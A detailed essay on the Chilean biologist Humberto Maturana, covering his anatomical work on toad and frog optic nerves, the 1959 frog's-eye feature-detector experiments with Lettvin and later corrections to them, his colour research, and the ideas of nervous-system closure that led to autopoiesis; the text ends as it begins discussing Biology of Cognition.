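# Humberto Maturana: his scientific career and ideas, from the frog's eye to the Instituto Matríztico

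## Medicine in Santiago, anatomy in London and a doctorate at Harvard

Humberto Maturana Romesín (14 September 1928 – 6 May 2021) was a Chilean biologist who studied how eyes and brains work and later proposed a general account of what living things are. He became known for a study of frog vision, published in 1959 with Jerome Lettvin and two other colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and for the theory of autopoiesis, his word for the way a living thing continually produces itself.

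Maturana began studying medicine at the Universidad de Chile in Santiago in 1948 and left for University College London in 1954. He received a doctorate in biology from Harvard in 1958 and then worked at MIT. In 1960 he returned to the Universidad de Chile, where he spent the rest of his university career apart from periods abroad. In 1972 he published a book on autopoiesis with Francisco Varela, a student who had become his collaborator. He won Chile's National Prize for Natural Sciences in 1994, and in 2000 he and Ximena Dávila founded the Instituto Matríztico, a centre for the study of biology and culture. The book's date comes from a tribute by Nogueroles Jové (2022), *Humberto Maturana. Ciencia, educación y democracia desde la biología del amor*. The other dates from 1954 onwards come from a history of Chilean neuroscience by Larraín-Valenzuela, Herrera-Guzmán and colleagues (2022),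 *Aportes históricos de la neurociencia cognitiva y su emergencia en Chile*.

Maturana is now best known for his theories, but he trained as an anatomist and spent most of the 1950s cutting, staining and counting nerve fibres.

### Medical school and the sanatorium

Biographers disagree about whether Maturana started medicine in 1948 or 1950. His own account supports 1948. In his introduction to Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), he mentions a poem he wrote in 1948, "in my first year as a medical student". He finished secondary school in 1947, which also fits the earlier date. The later date may mark a return to the course after illness, but this is a guess.

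It is unclear whether Maturana ever qualified as a medical doctor, but he probably did not. According to the biographical note to *The second creation*, Bernhard Poerksen's interview with him in Telepolis, he studied medicine in Chile. According to Nogueroles Jové, he studied medicine and biology there. The only earned degree either source mentions is his Harvard doctorate.

The 1948 poem contrasts death as an onlooker sees it with death as the dying person experiences it. Maturana did not think it very good, but he saw in it an early form of the question he spent his career on, which was what kind of system a living thing must be if it can die. In the Telepolis interview he recalled either a different poem or the same one differently. In that account he was fourteen and wrote about the difference between a corpse, which had once been alive, and a rock, which had not. He reasoned that being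 alive cannot be a property of matter, since a body can lose its life while its matter remains.

Maturana had tuberculosis several times as a child, and in 1949 he was in a mountain sanatorium with the disease again, under orders to do nothing. He read two books in secret. One was Nietzsche's *Thus Spake Zarathustra*, in which the spirit turns into a camel, then a lion, then a child. Maturana thought that if he survived, he would start again from the beginning like the child. The other book was *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* by the British biologist Julian Huxley. Towards the end, Huxley argues that evolutionary progress means increasing independence from the environment, which would make human beings the most advanced living things. Maturana, who could not leave his bed, decided that Huxley was wrong.

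In place of progress, Maturana proposed that the purpose of a dog is to be a dog, which he admitted sounded like a tautology. He then made the stronger claim that whatever happens to a living being has to do only with itself. If someone steps on a dog's tail and the dog bites, it bites because it wants to avoid pain, so the bite has to do with the dog.

This is a weak refutation of Huxley, who was comparing kinds of animal over evolutionary time. One bedridden patient is little evidence against a trend like that. The dog is a better example, though it supports less than Maturana concluded from it. It shows that the dog's own make-up determines what the dog does when someone steps on it, but not that the foot is irrelevant, since there would have been no bite without it. The later theory needed to answer this difficulty.

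Maturana may well have had some version of the idea in 1949, but the clear wording comes from the interview, more than fifty years after the sanatorium. By then he had long since worked out a theory of living things as autonomous systems and had every reason to find its beginnings in his youth. In the history he wrote for his book with Varela, more than twenty years before the interview, he goes straight from the poem of 1948 to his departure in 1954 without mentioning a sanatorium. He connects his search for a way to describe living things as autonomous with the lectures he gave to medical students after 1960.

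### University College London

In 1954 Maturana went to London on a Rockefeller Foundation scholarship to study anatomy and neurophysiology with J. Z. Young, a zoologist known for his work on the squid's giant nerve fibre. Maturana later described himself as an "invisible" student there, because the college never formally admitted him. He remembered Young's remark that in a given language one can say only what the language permits. In his book with Varela, he recalls coming to agree in the 1960s, when he could not find words for what he wanted to say about living systems.

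In London he studied the optic nerve. Following his work there and at Harvard requires some anatomy, explained here using the frog as an example, with figures from Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*.

Light falls on the retina, a thin sheet of nervous tissue at the back of the eye. The retina's rods and cones respond to the light and pass signals through a middle layer of connecting neurons to the retinal ganglion cells. Each ganglion cell has a long fibre, or axon, that leaves the eye, and together these fibres form the optic nerve. In the frog, the nerve from each eye crosses to the other side of the head, where most of its fibres end in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain.

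A frog's retina has about 1 million rods and cones, 2.5 to 3.5 million connecting neurons, and half a million ganglion cells. Each ganglion cell receives signals that began in many thousands of rods and cones, most of which also supply neighbouring ganglion cells. Lettvin and colleagues pointed out that this would be a poor design for copying an image to the brain point by point.

A cell's receptive field is the patch of the visual scene in which a stimulus changes the cell's activity. The physiologist H. K. Hartline, who introduced the term, used it for a patch of the retina, which is nearly equivalent because each spot on the retina receives light from one direction. Lettvin and colleagues widened the definition slightly to include a ring around some of Hartline's patches, where a change of light cannot make the cell fire by itself but does alter its response to events in the middle.

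Nerve fibres are either myelinated or unmyelinated. A myelinated fibre has an insulating sheath made of layers of membrane wound round it in a spiral, broken at intervals by gaps called nodes of Ranvier. It is comparatively thick and carries signals fast. An unmyelinated fibre has no sheath, is thinner and carries signals more slowly.

### The toad's optic nerve

Ganglion cells send signals from the eye to the brain. In London, Maturana asked whether the optic nerve also contains efferent fibres, which carry signals from the brain to the eye. If it does, the brain may influence what the retina sends it.

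He cut the optic nerve on one side in toads (*Bufo bufo*) and kept the animals alive for weeks to months. He then examined both stumps of the nerve, one attached to the eye and the other to the brain, using two standard stains. Weigert's method colours myelin, and Holmes's method uses silver to show the fibres.

The experiment required a long wait because cut nerve fibres take time to degenerate. The part of a fibre separated from its cell body degenerates, while the part still attached can survive. A ganglion cell has its cell body in the eye, so its fibre should persist in the stump on the eye's side and disappear from the stump on the brain's side. An efferent fibre, whose cell body is in the brain, should show the reverse pattern. Any healthy fibres left in the brain's stump after the wait therefore presumably come from cells in the brain. Maturana concluded from his stumps that the toad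 does have efferent fibres, and he published the result in the *Journal of Anatomy* in January 1958.

This inference was reasonable but indirect. Surviving fibres in a stump do not show which brain cells they belong to, where in the retina they used to end, or what they do. Frogs can also regrow a cut optic nerve, as Maturana helped to show at MIT in 1959. If toads can too, some of the fibres found in the brain's stump after several months might be new growth from the eye. A longer wait lets the severed fibres disappear more completely but also allows more time for regrowth.

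Later anatomists have found efferent fibres in many animals, which makes it likely that his conclusion was right. Uchiyama (2009), in *Centrifugal pathways to the retina*, describes two types of pathway from brain to retina in vertebrates, which differ in where the cell bodies lie and whether they connect with the optic tectum. In birds the cell bodies form a distinct cluster, the isthmo-optic nucleus. Amphibians have no such cluster, which probably made their efferent fibres harder to identify. According to a 2024 review, *Nerve fibre organisation in the human optic nerve and chiasm*, anatomists have found small numbers of these fibres in the optic nerves of most non-human species; one estimate for monkeys and apes is about 1% of the fibres in the visual pathway.

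Researchers still dispute whether the human optic nerve contains efferent fibres at all. Some early investigators examined human optic nerves after the removal of an eye, found fibres that seemed to have survived, and estimated that efferent fibres made up as much as 10% of the total. Maturana used the same reasoning with toads, but the survival of fibres in a stump is evidently not enough by itself to settle the question.

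### Half a million fibres

When the toad paper came out, Maturana was already at Harvard, working for a doctorate under George B. Chapman, a cell biologist who specialised in structures too small to see with an ordinary microscope. Maturana used an electron microscope to study the optic nerves of anurans, the group that includes frogs and toads. The subject followed naturally from his work in London, and he presumably chose it, since Chapman himself never worked on frogs or optic nerves.

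The advantage of the electron microscope is its resolution. A light microscope cannot separate two objects less than about 0.2 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) apart. *The Fine Anatomy of the Optic Nerve of Anurans*, the published version of Maturana's thesis work, gives the unmyelinated fibres a diameter of 0.15 to 0.6 µm and the gaps between them a width of 0.009 to 0.025 µm. The thinnest fibres are below the light microscope's limit, and the gaps are far below it. Under a light microscope, a tight bundle of such fibres tends to merge into one mass, while the myelinated fibres, with their thick sheaths, stand out clearly. With the electron microscope, Maturana could see each fibre separately.

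He found that the fibres run in compact bundles, each with one or more glial cells (the supporting cells of nervous tissue) around it. Myelinated and unmyelinated fibres share the same bundles. Every glial cell touches many fibres, so it was very difficult to trace which cell had made which sheath, but the spiral layering suggested to Maturana that the sheaths form in much the same way as in the nerves of the body. Fibres move continually from one bundle to another along the nerve, and as Lettvin and colleagues later put it, "no two fibres stay adjacent" for long. A fibre's position in the nerve is therefore almost no guide to the part of the retina it came from.

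The most important result was that the frog's optic nerve contains about half a million fibres, with about thirty unmyelinated ones for every myelinated one.

Maturana's fibre total was ten times the earlier estimates from light microscopy, as Lettvin and colleagues report. Writers on Maturana sometimes credit him with finding thirty times as many fibres as anyone had before, but thirty to one is the ratio of unmyelinated to myelinated fibres. At that ratio, half a million fibres would include roughly 16,000 myelinated ones, or about 3%, the percentage Lettvin (1998) also gives in his memoir, *Jerome Lettvin*. Anyone who assumes that earlier anatomists had seen only the myelinated fibres will conclude that Maturana multiplied the total by thirty. But a tenth of half a million is 50,000, so the earlier estimates must have included many unmyelinated fibres or been too high for what those anatomists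 could see.

The new total also agreed with the number of ganglion cells in the retina, about half a million, as expected if each cell sends one fibre down the nerve. On the older estimate of 50,000 fibres, nine in ten ganglion cells would have had no fibre to the brain and no obvious function. However, the agreement does not show whether the nerve also contains the efferent fibres discussed in the toad paper. If they made up 1% of the nerve, there would be about 5,000 of them, a number that could easily be lost in the rounding of these totals.

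Sources differ on whether the thesis dates from 1958 or 1959. Telepolis and Larraín-Valenzuela and colleagues both put the doctorate in 1958, which is the better date. Maturana began publishing the results in 1959 with a short report in *Nature* on the numbers of fibres and ganglion cells. Lettvin remembered finishing the frog experiments with him by 1957, which would place them before the degree. The two projects may have overlapped, but Lettvin was writing some forty years later and his dates may be slightly wrong.

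Lettvin had a practical interest in the thesis. Hartline, and after him the physiologist Horace Barlow, had recorded the electrical signals of single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. Lettvin thought they had obviously recorded from myelinated fibres, which are much easier to pick up. If Maturana's count was right, everything physiologists knew about the output of the frog's eye came from about 3% of its fibres. Young, who knew Lettvin from the marine station at Naples, had put the two men in touch, and Lettvin invited Maturana to join his laboratory at MIT.

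## The frog's-eye experiments at MIT

Lettvin trained as a psychiatrist before he took up nerve physiology, and he had worked in MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics since 1951. Warren McCulloch, an older neurophysiologist in the same group, wanted to answer philosophers' questions about knowledge by experimenting on the nervous system. Walter Pitts, a self-taught logician, had been Lettvin's friend since their teens. McCulloch and Pitts had argued in 1943 that a network of idealised nerve cells could carry out logical operations, and in a 1947 paper they turned to how such networks might recognise patterns (Ceruti and Damiano, *Plural Embodiment(s) of Mind*, 2018). The frog study grew out of the 1947 paper.

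The experiments used frogs partly because Alex Andrew, a visitor from Glasgow, thought experiments on cats barbaric. Andrew later objected to experiments on frogs too, but by then Lettvin had some interesting results and did not want to stop. Frogs also suited the purpose because their retina is much the same all over, with no central area of sharp vision, and their eyes do not move to follow things.

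Lettvin and Maturana did the experiments. Lettvin admitted that he could not match Maturana's delicacy in surgery. McCulloch and Pitts raised questions that Lettvin and Maturana had to answer with new tests, and Oliver Selfridge, who worked on machines for recognising patterns, helped to write the paper. Lettvin thought that he and Maturana got on well, but Maturana's wife later told Lettvin's wife that Maturana used to come home furious and lie awake cursing Lettvin. Lettvin wrote that in retrospect he did not blame Maturana.

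Lettvin's date of 1957 for the end of the work is probably too early. By Lettvin's own account, Maturana already had the Harvard fibre counts when he came to him, and the two then spent more than half a year without recording from a single unmyelinated fibre. *Neurophysiology*, the section by McCulloch, Wall and colleagues (1959) in the laboratory's quarterly report for April 1959, covers frog vision among other subjects. The July instalment, *Neurophysiology* (1959), reports the nerve-regrowth result. The regrowth experiment took about three months and built on earlier recordings from the tectum, so the main findings were probably in place by early 1959. The journal received the manuscript that September.

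### What spots of light had shown

Lettvin and colleagues thought everyone had always assumed that the eye mainly senses light and sends the brain a kind of copy of how the light falls on it. They set out to test this assumption.

Hartline had recorded from single fibres while shining small spots of light on the frog's retina, and found three kinds. ON fibres fire when a spot appears, OFF fibres fire when it disappears, and ON-OFF fibres fire briefly both times. Barlow then found that an OFF fibre adds up the dimming over its whole receptive field. An ON-OFF fibre responds to differences, so a light at the edge of its field weakens its response to a light in the middle. Barlow also noticed that ON-OFF fibres are very sensitive to movement.

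Lettvin and colleagues acknowledged that these results had already weakened the assumption, since a fibre that responds to light over a wide area cannot transmit the brightness of a single point. One could still hold that the retina merely condenses the picture and leaves all the interpretation to the brain, but they doubted this for two reasons. The receptive fields were so wide that the resulting picture would be badly blurred, which left no obvious use for the retina's fine mosaic of rods and cones. And a spot of light has a size, an edge and a curvature as well as a brightness, so a physiologist who uses only spots cannot tell which of these the fibre is responding to.

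### Magnets, a hemisphere and an accident

Maturana and Lettvin opened a small flap of bone in the frog's skull, either behind the eye to reach the optic nerve or over the brain to reach the optic tectum, and inserted a fine metal electrode. The frog lay stretched out on a cork platform under a moist cloth, a position in which frogs keep still. Its eye faced the matte grey inside of an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches (36 cm) across. Small objects fixed to magnets clung to this surface, and the experimenters moved them with a larger magnet on the outside. One degree of the frog's visual field corresponded to about 3 mm on the hemisphere.

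They judged most of the results by ear, listening to the fibre's activity over a loudspeaker. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues explained in their 1961 follow-up, *Two Remarks on the Visual System of the Frog*, that taking records had led them to standardise their method too early, so they made only the records they needed as illustrations. For each fibre, they wanted to know which events produced the greatest and least responses, and what they could change in the image without changing the response.

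This is a good way to discover what a fibre responds to, but it yields few measurements. In a later progress report, also called *Neurophysiology*, members of the same MIT group described the findings as "qualitative and somewhat intuitive" and planned an exact mathematical treatment. Lettvin and colleagues had anticipated this criticism in 1959, pointing out that to measure the effect of curvature alone, they would have had to try every arrangement of three spots, moving in many different ways.

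The first recording from an unmyelinated fibre came by accident. Experimenters usually checked whether an electrode had reached an optic fibre by switching a light on and off, and if nothing happened, they pushed the electrode further in. One day the light had produced no response, and Maturana reached out to advance the electrode. As his hand moved, a mutter came from the loudspeaker. He stopped, and they tried the light again, with no result. When he moved his hand again, the mutter came back. The frog could see his hand, and the fibre was responding to it. The light test alone would have missed fibres like this one.

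### Four kinds of fibre

Lettvin and colleagues sorted nearly all the fibres into four groups, each carrying the result of a different operation on the image. The figures below combine those from 1959 with the revised field sizes in *Two Remarks*.

| Operation | What makes the fibre fire | Fibre type | Width of receptive field | Conduction speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast | A sharp edge, moving or still | Unmyelinated | 2–4° | 0.2–0.5 m/s |
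| Net convexity | A small or sharply curved dark shape that moves or has just moved | Unmyelinated | 3–5° | 0.2–0.5 m/s |
| Moving edge | Any distinct edge, but only while it moves | Myelinated | 7–12° | About 2 m/s |
| Net dimming | A fall in brightness, above all in the middle of the field | Myelinated | About 15° | About 10 m/s |

There was also a rare fifth kind, which fires faster the darker the surroundings are.

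The responses of the four main groups hardly changed when the experimenters dimmed the lighting by a factor of 300. This is strong evidence against the copying assumption, because a copy of the light on the retina would have changed a great deal, while the edges and shapes in the scene stayed where they were.

The convexity fibres were new, but the moving-edge fibres are Hartline's ON-OFF fibres and the dimming fibres are his OFF fibres. Lettvin and colleagues also identified the contrast fibres with his ON fibres, because a well-focused spot of light has a sharp edge. This is hard to reconcile with Lettvin's later remark that Hartline and Barlow had obviously recorded from myelinated fibres, since the contrast fibres are unmyelinated. Either Hartline had recorded from some unmyelinated fibres without knowing it, or the identification is wrong.

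### The convexity detector

A convexity fibre fires when a small dark object, up to about 3° wide, moves through its receptive field, but not when the lights go on or off. If the object stops inside the field, the fibre keeps firing for a long time. A tenth of a second of darkness stops the firing, which does not resume until the object moves again, if only slightly.

The name comes from tests of shape. Lettvin and colleagues took a fibre with a field about 7° wide and moved a dark square across it, 8° on each side and therefore slightly too big to fit. The fibre did not respond when the square entered with a straight edge in front, but responded well when it entered with a corner in front. The response depends on how sharply the dark shape bulges into the field, not on the amount of darkness, since the square darkens the field in both cases. The response grew with the curvature of the outline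 until the object was about half as wide as the field, and then fell off for objects smaller than about 1°. Even so, the smallest object that could excite these fibres was less than a twentieth of a degree across, or about 0.15 mm on the hemisphere.

The best-known test used a large colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view. The experimenters held it about seven inches from the eye and waved it, and the fibre did not respond. They then used a magnet to perch a fly-sized object, 1° across, on the picture. The fibre responded strongly when they moved only the object, but not when they fixed the object to the picture and moved the two together.

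The object has to move relative to its background to excite the fibre. Movement across the retina is not enough, because the object's image crossed the retina in both of the last two cases. Patterns of dots gave the same result. The fibre barely responded when the whole pattern moved, but if one dot moved differently from the rest, the fibre responded as though that dot were moving alone. This would presumably keep the fibres quiet when the frog moves and the whole scene shifts.

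In 1960 the four men published a 47-page account in the *Journal of General Physiology*, with Maturana as first author. Their first paper had been twelve pages long. *The frog's eye*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, reproduces one of the 1960 paper's recordings, in which a single convexity cell fires intensely as a dark object 1° wide moves through its receptive field.

The group looked to anatomy to explain how a single cell might do all this, and Maturana added his own observations to the drawings that the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal had made in the 1890s. The frog's ganglion cells come in five shapes, which differ in their dendrites, the branches on which a nerve cell receives signals. In *Two Remarks*, Lettvin and colleagues matched these shapes to the four operations and the rare fifth kind of fibre. They assigned the convexity detectors a cell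 whose branches put out twigs all along their length, some reaching one level of the retina and some another. They guessed that one level carries signals about boundaries and the other carries signals about dimming. If so, a cell of this shape could combine the two at many small places in its field, and so respond to the geometry of an edge. They called the proposal "a program rather than a solution". It rested mainly on matching the width of the dendrites to the width of the receptive fields, and they had not recorded from a cell and then examined that same cell's shape.

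### Four maps in the tectum

Maturana had found at Harvard that the fibres are jumbled in the optic nerve. They regain their order in the tectum, where Lettvin and colleagues found that each of the four groups forms its own continuous map of the retina in a separate layer. The contrast fibres end in the top layer, followed by the convexity, moving-edge and dimming fibres, so the slowest fibres end nearest the surface and the fastest end deepest. The maps are aligned, so an electrode pushed straight down passes through four layers that respond to different features of the same part of the scene.

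Roger Sperry, an American neurobiologist, had proposed that when the optic nerve is cut, its fibres grow back to the places where they originally ended. To test this, Maturana and his colleagues cut one optic nerve in a few frogs, separated the stumps to make sure the cut was complete, and waited about three months. They then compared the map from the cut nerve with that from the intact one. The fibres had returned to the right regions, as Sperry had proposed. They had also returned to the right depths, with the four layers in their original order and no mixing.

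The new maps were coarser than the old ones. In one frog, 90 days after the cut, the area of retina connected with a single point in the tectum was three or four times as large as normal. In another, after 120 days, it was barely twice as large. The map may sharpen with time, although two frogs are too few to show it. More importantly, the regrowing fibres could not have found their way by keeping next to their old neighbours, because they were already scrambled before the nerve was cut. Something about each fibre, or about the place where it belongs, must have guided it to the right position and layer.

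### How much the eye interprets

Lettvin and colleagues concluded that the eye speaks to the brain "in a language already highly organized and interpreted". They compared the eye to a man who watches the clouds and reports them to a weather station in code. He sees only patterns of light, but his code has terms for types of cloud, so anyone who tried to work out the code by flashing lights at him would fail. They thought the four operations were closer to perception than to sensation.

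They went further and called the built-in character of these operations a "physiological synthetic *a priori*". The phrase adapts Immanuel Kant's term for knowledge that experience depends on and so cannot supply. Ceruti and Damiano trace the idea to McCulloch, who had taken it from his own teacher in the 1930s. The 1959 paper, which Maturana coauthored, describes the eye as informing the brain about the outside world, but he later rejected the notion that the brain represents that world at all.

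The experiments support "organized" better than "interpreted". They show that the retina separates edges, curved shapes, movement and dimming before any signal reaches the brain. Calling this interpretation adds the claim that the signals mean something to the frog, such as food. The evidence for that claim is that what excites a convexity fibre resembles what a frog eats. The frogs lay still under a cloth, and nobody tested whether activity in the convexity fibres makes a frog snap.

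The name "bug detector" depends on the same resemblance. Lettvin and colleagues wrote that they were tempted to call the convexity fibres "bug perceivers", and asked whether one could better describe a system for detecting a bug within reach. The conditions that excite the fibres fit a fly very well, since it is small and dark and moves in jerks, independently of the grass behind it. But the corner of a large square also excites them. Barlow, who agreed with much of the work, wrote with colleagues in 1964 that "we do not feel happy with the names they give their units", a remark quoted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists* (2014). By 1961 the four men themselves were using the clumsier but more accurate name "movement-gated, dark convex boundary detectors".

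Frogs and toads also make distinctions that require detecting more than a small dark shape. The review *Evolutionary aspects of self- and world consciousness in vertebrates* summarises work by Jörg-Peter Ewert in which the animals treated a small horizontal stripe as prey and a vertical one as a possible predator. It also cites David Ingle's evidence that frogs steer round obstacles using a second visual pathway, outside the tectum. This evidence corrects the 1959 paper's suggestion that a frog may not see the stationary parts of its surroundings.

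*Two Remarks* gives good evidence that a frog's recognition of objects continues beyond the retina. In the tectum, Lettvin and colleagues found cells they named "sameness neurons", each of which responds to almost the whole visual field. Once a small moving object has excited such a cell, the cell fires at every jerk and turn the object makes. When two objects were in view, some of these cells responded to the movements of only one at a time. The group also found "newness neurons", which respond to a moving object but hardly at all if it takes the same path again within five to ten seconds. Some newness neurons send fibres back along the optic nerve, so the group had found a probable source for efferent fibres like those Maturana had looked for in the toad.

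"Feature detector" is a safer name for the convexity fibres than "bug detector". It means a nerve cell that responds to a particular pattern rather than to light as such, and it leaves open what the pattern is for. The introduction to Lettvin's memoir credits him with the first demonstration of feature detectors in the visual system. That is a little generous, given Barlow's earlier findings on ON-OFF fibres and movement, but nobody before 1959 had described a cell as selective as the convexity detector.

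### Doubts about the recordings

In 1959 the group assumed that an electrode in the upper tectum picks up signals from the endings of optic nerve fibres. There are few cell bodies in those layers, and the signals resembled those in the nerve. Another laboratory supported the assumption in 1974. But this reading did not explain why the electrode picked up signals from many optic fibres only where they branched, though these fibres first run a long way across the tectum.

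Lettvin returned to the problem in the 1980s with the graduate student Arthur Grant. As Lettvin, Searle and colleagues reported in *Physiology*, a chapter of an MIT progress report, Grant and Lettvin looked for places in the tectum where stimulating either eye produced exactly the same electrical signal. Two separate fibres would almost never produce identical signals, so a match would mean that both eyes were driving one structure, which could not be the ending of a fibre from either eye. They found five such places in a single frog.

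Grant then identified the structure. In a later report, *Neurophysiology and Neural Computation*, Lettvin, Grant and colleagues described it as a cluster of tiny swellings, like a bunch of grapes, attached to a dendrite of a tectal cell. Most optic fibres end on these swellings. The signals therefore come from the receiving cells, and the group said that the 1959 paper had been wrong about their source. Grant and Lettvin published the reinterpretation in 1991. Lettvin wrote in his memoir that each cluster's activity reflects that of many neighbouring ganglion cells of the same type.

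The four maps remain valid as maps of function after this correction, since each layer still responds in its own way to the right part of the scene. But the correction changes how the regrowth result should be interpreted. Nobody had cut the tectal cells, so their clusters had been in the correct layers all along. The experiment showed that the regrown fibres had reconnected with clusters of the right kind. If a cluster's signal reflects many fibres at once, a few stray ones might have gone undetected, which makes "no mixing" a weaker claim than it sounded in 1959.

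The correction casts the most doubt on the convexity detector, because every record of it printed in the 1959 paper came from the tectum and so, on the later view, from tectal cells. The group had also recorded from unmyelinated fibres in the optic nerve itself. The correction does not apply to those recordings, but Lettvin wrote in 1998 that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever repeated them.

Other work has supported the broader claim that the retina analyses the image. Muntz (1964), in *Vision in Frogs*, described fibres in the frog's optic nerve that respond mainly to blue light. The four operations do not involve colour, and the group had acknowledged in *Two Remarks* that this left its account incomplete. For mammals, Kovács-Öller, Dedek and Hillier (2022) begin *Visual code* from the view that the retina turns the visual field into distinct channels of information, which go to various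 brain areas. These channels may differ from the frog's. Lettvin and colleagues warned in 1959 that their interpretation applied only to the frog, and added in 1961 that the operations differ even in other amphibians.

Physiologists now have less occasion to check the original recordings. According to *A frog's eye view* (Donner and Yovanovich, 2020), frogs and toads were important in vision research from the mid-nineteenth century until the 1980s, but researchers have largely neglected them in the twenty-first century.

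## The Universidad de Chile years: cognition, autopoiesis and the 1994 National Prize

In 1960 Maturana joined the medical school of the Universidad de Chile as a research associate. He helped teach general biology to medical students and planned to study vision in birds the way he and Lettvin had studied it in the frog. His lectures were popular. Nogueroles Jové writes that he once came to class with a snake in his pocket to show that the way a snake moves depends on the ground beneath it.

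### A student's question

That year Maturana told a class that life began about three and a half billion years ago, and a student asked him what had begun. Maturana blushed and told the student to come back in a year. He could list things that organisms do, such as growing, reproducing and responding to stimuli. But as he explained in his introduction to the book he wrote with Varela, nobody can tell whether such a list is complete without already knowing what a living thing is. A list can also exclude things that are alive, such as mules, which can hardly ever reproduce.

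He tried several answers in his lectures. At first he distinguished systems that can be described only by reference to themselves, such as animals, from systems like a car, whose purpose lies outside them. This did not satisfy him, because it left out the processes that make an animal self-contained. In the Telepolis interview he dates the breakthrough to 1963, when he and a microbiologist friend were discussing whether information in a cell might flow from the cytoplasm back to the nucleus. Maturana drew a diagram on the blackboard showing that DNA takes part in making proteins, and that proteins, as enzymes, take part in making DNA. He decided that this circularity makes a living thing a separate, autonomous unit. Biologists already knew both halves of the circle, but Maturana proposed that life began when such a circle first closed.

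He also helped to set up the university's Faculty of Sciences. His colleague Carlos Martinoya suggested it in 1961, so that students could train as researchers from the start instead of first qualifying as doctors or engineers. The university created an Institute of Sciences in November 1962 and the faculty on 14 January 1965. Nogueroles Jové credits Maturana with founding both, but in the recollections Muñoz Gálvez collected in *La Facultad de Ciencias relatada por sus protagonistas* (2015), Maturana claimed only to have been one of ten founding professors. Another founder, the physiologist Mario Luxoro, recalled deans who did not want a competitor, while Maturana recalled some worry about money but no hostility.

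### Pigeons and colour

The frog paper had assumed that an objective world exists outside the animal, and that the animal gets information about this world and uses it to work out what to do. Maturana and Samy Frenk made the same assumption when they began to study form vision in pigeons in 1961. It caused no problems as they sorted the pigeon's retinal ganglion cells into many classes, but it did from 1964, when Gabriela Uribe joined them and they began to study colour.

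Like other physiologists, they found ganglion cells with opposite responses to different parts of the spectrum. These cells were hard to relate to the colours people see, because many different combinations of wavelengths and shapes produce colour experiences that a person cannot tell apart. Anyone who starts from the light and looks for the nervous activity that corresponds to each colour will therefore find no fixed match.

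So they tried correlating the activity of the retina with the observer's experience of colour instead of with the light. To do this, they had to find a way to characterise the activity of the ganglion cells without reference to the stimulus, and to treat a person's report of a colour as if it represented the state of the whole nervous system. They published the result in 1968 as *A biological theory of relativistic colour coding in the primate retina*. The move from pigeons to primates makes sense, since a pigeon cannot report what colour it sees. According to Maturana, the method generated the observer's entire colour space, the full range of colours a person can distinguish. He thought this result was fundamental and complained that hardly anyone knew the paper.

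Maturana's colour work is a good argument against matching each colour to a wavelength, but a weaker one against the idea that vision gives us information about the world. The visual system might compare the light from different parts of a scene to estimate the colour of surfaces, which changes much less than the light falling on them. Colour experience would then depend on relations within the scene, as Maturana found, and still carry information about objects. The more radical conclusion he drew next was therefore consistent with his results but did not follow from them.

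### Closing the nervous system

Maturana concluded that the nervous system is closed. His argument runs roughly as follows.

One of Maturana's premises was that the effect of something acting on a system depends on the system's own make-up at that moment. He called this structural determination.

Premise 2: The nervous system is a network of neurons in which a change of activity leads only to further changes of activity.

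Premise 3: Nothing in the operation of this network distinguishes a perception from a hallucination.

Maturana concluded that the outside world can trigger changes in the nervous system but cannot determine what those changes are, so perceiving is not taking in an external reality.

In the story of the dog, the foot triggers the bite but does not specify it. In his preface to *From Being to Doing* (Maturana and Poerksen, 2004), Maturana applied the same principle to everything made of molecules, including people. He also thought that others could have reached the idea of closure earlier, from experiments in the 1940s in which a biologist named Stone rotated the eyes of salamanders. A salamander with an upside-down eye lunges the wrong way for food, so its own wiring evidently determines where it lunges.

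The third premise is true of a single moment at most. A person who suspects a hallucination can walk round the object or try to touch it. Maturana could answer that this only produces more nervous activity, but that activity would usually be different if nothing were there.

A more basic difficulty is that sensory cells, such as the frog's convexity fibres, do respond to the world. The frog's make-up determines their response, but a structurally determined change can still carry information about its cause. The properties of mercury and glass determine how far the column in a thermometer rises, and we can still read the temperature from it.

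Maturana asked how an organism comes to have a structure that lets it manage in its environment, rather than how it obtains information about that environment. His answer was structural coupling, in which an organism and its surroundings repeatedly trigger changes in each other. The organism's structure must keep changing in step with its surroundings, or the organism disintegrates. He thought structural coupling happens to anything, living or not, that can change through repeated encounters without ceasing to be the kind of thing it is. A leather shoe and the foot inside it would be an example.

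Structural coupling explains why a frog's nervous system suits a world with flies in it, but it does not answer the thermometer objection. If a long history has matched certain activity in the frog to small moving prey, one could equally say that this history is why the activity carries information about prey. Maturana held that such a correspondence exists only for an observer, who can see both the frog and the fly. The disagreement is then largely about what to call information, since both sides can accept the same account of what the neurons do.

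### Von Foerster and "Biology of Cognition"

Heinz von Foerster directed the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, a centre for cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. He and Maturana met by chance in 1963 and became lasting friends. In May 1968 students took over the Universidad de Chile to demand reform, and Maturana joined them. Normal teaching stopped for months. That September he accepted an invitation to von Foerster's laboratory.

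Von Foerster also asked Maturana to speak at a symposium on the anthropology of cognition in Chicago in March 1969. The organisers expected a survey of neurophysiology, but Maturana decided to leave out circuits and impulses and ask what happens in an organism when it knows something. While preparing the talk, he concluded that his questions about life and perception had the same answer, and he expanded the talk into the essay "Biology of Cognition".

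Accounts differ on where Maturana wrote the essay. According to a 2022 seminar notice from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, summarising a talk by the Chilean biologist Juan-Carlos Letelier, he wrote it during a sabbatical year at MIT in 1969. In his own account, Maturana mentions only Illinois, and the University of Illinois issued the essay as a report of von Foerster's laboratory. Illinois is more likely, although he may have visited MIT during the same stay. In his article on the period in *Cybernetics in Chile*, Letelier (2022) lists the report under 1969, but the usual date is 1970.

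*Biology of Cognition* (Maturana, 1970) starts from the principle that "anything said is said by an observer". An observer sees both an organism and its environment, but the organism has only its niche, the set of interactions open to it. The observer may be unable to detect parts of that niche.

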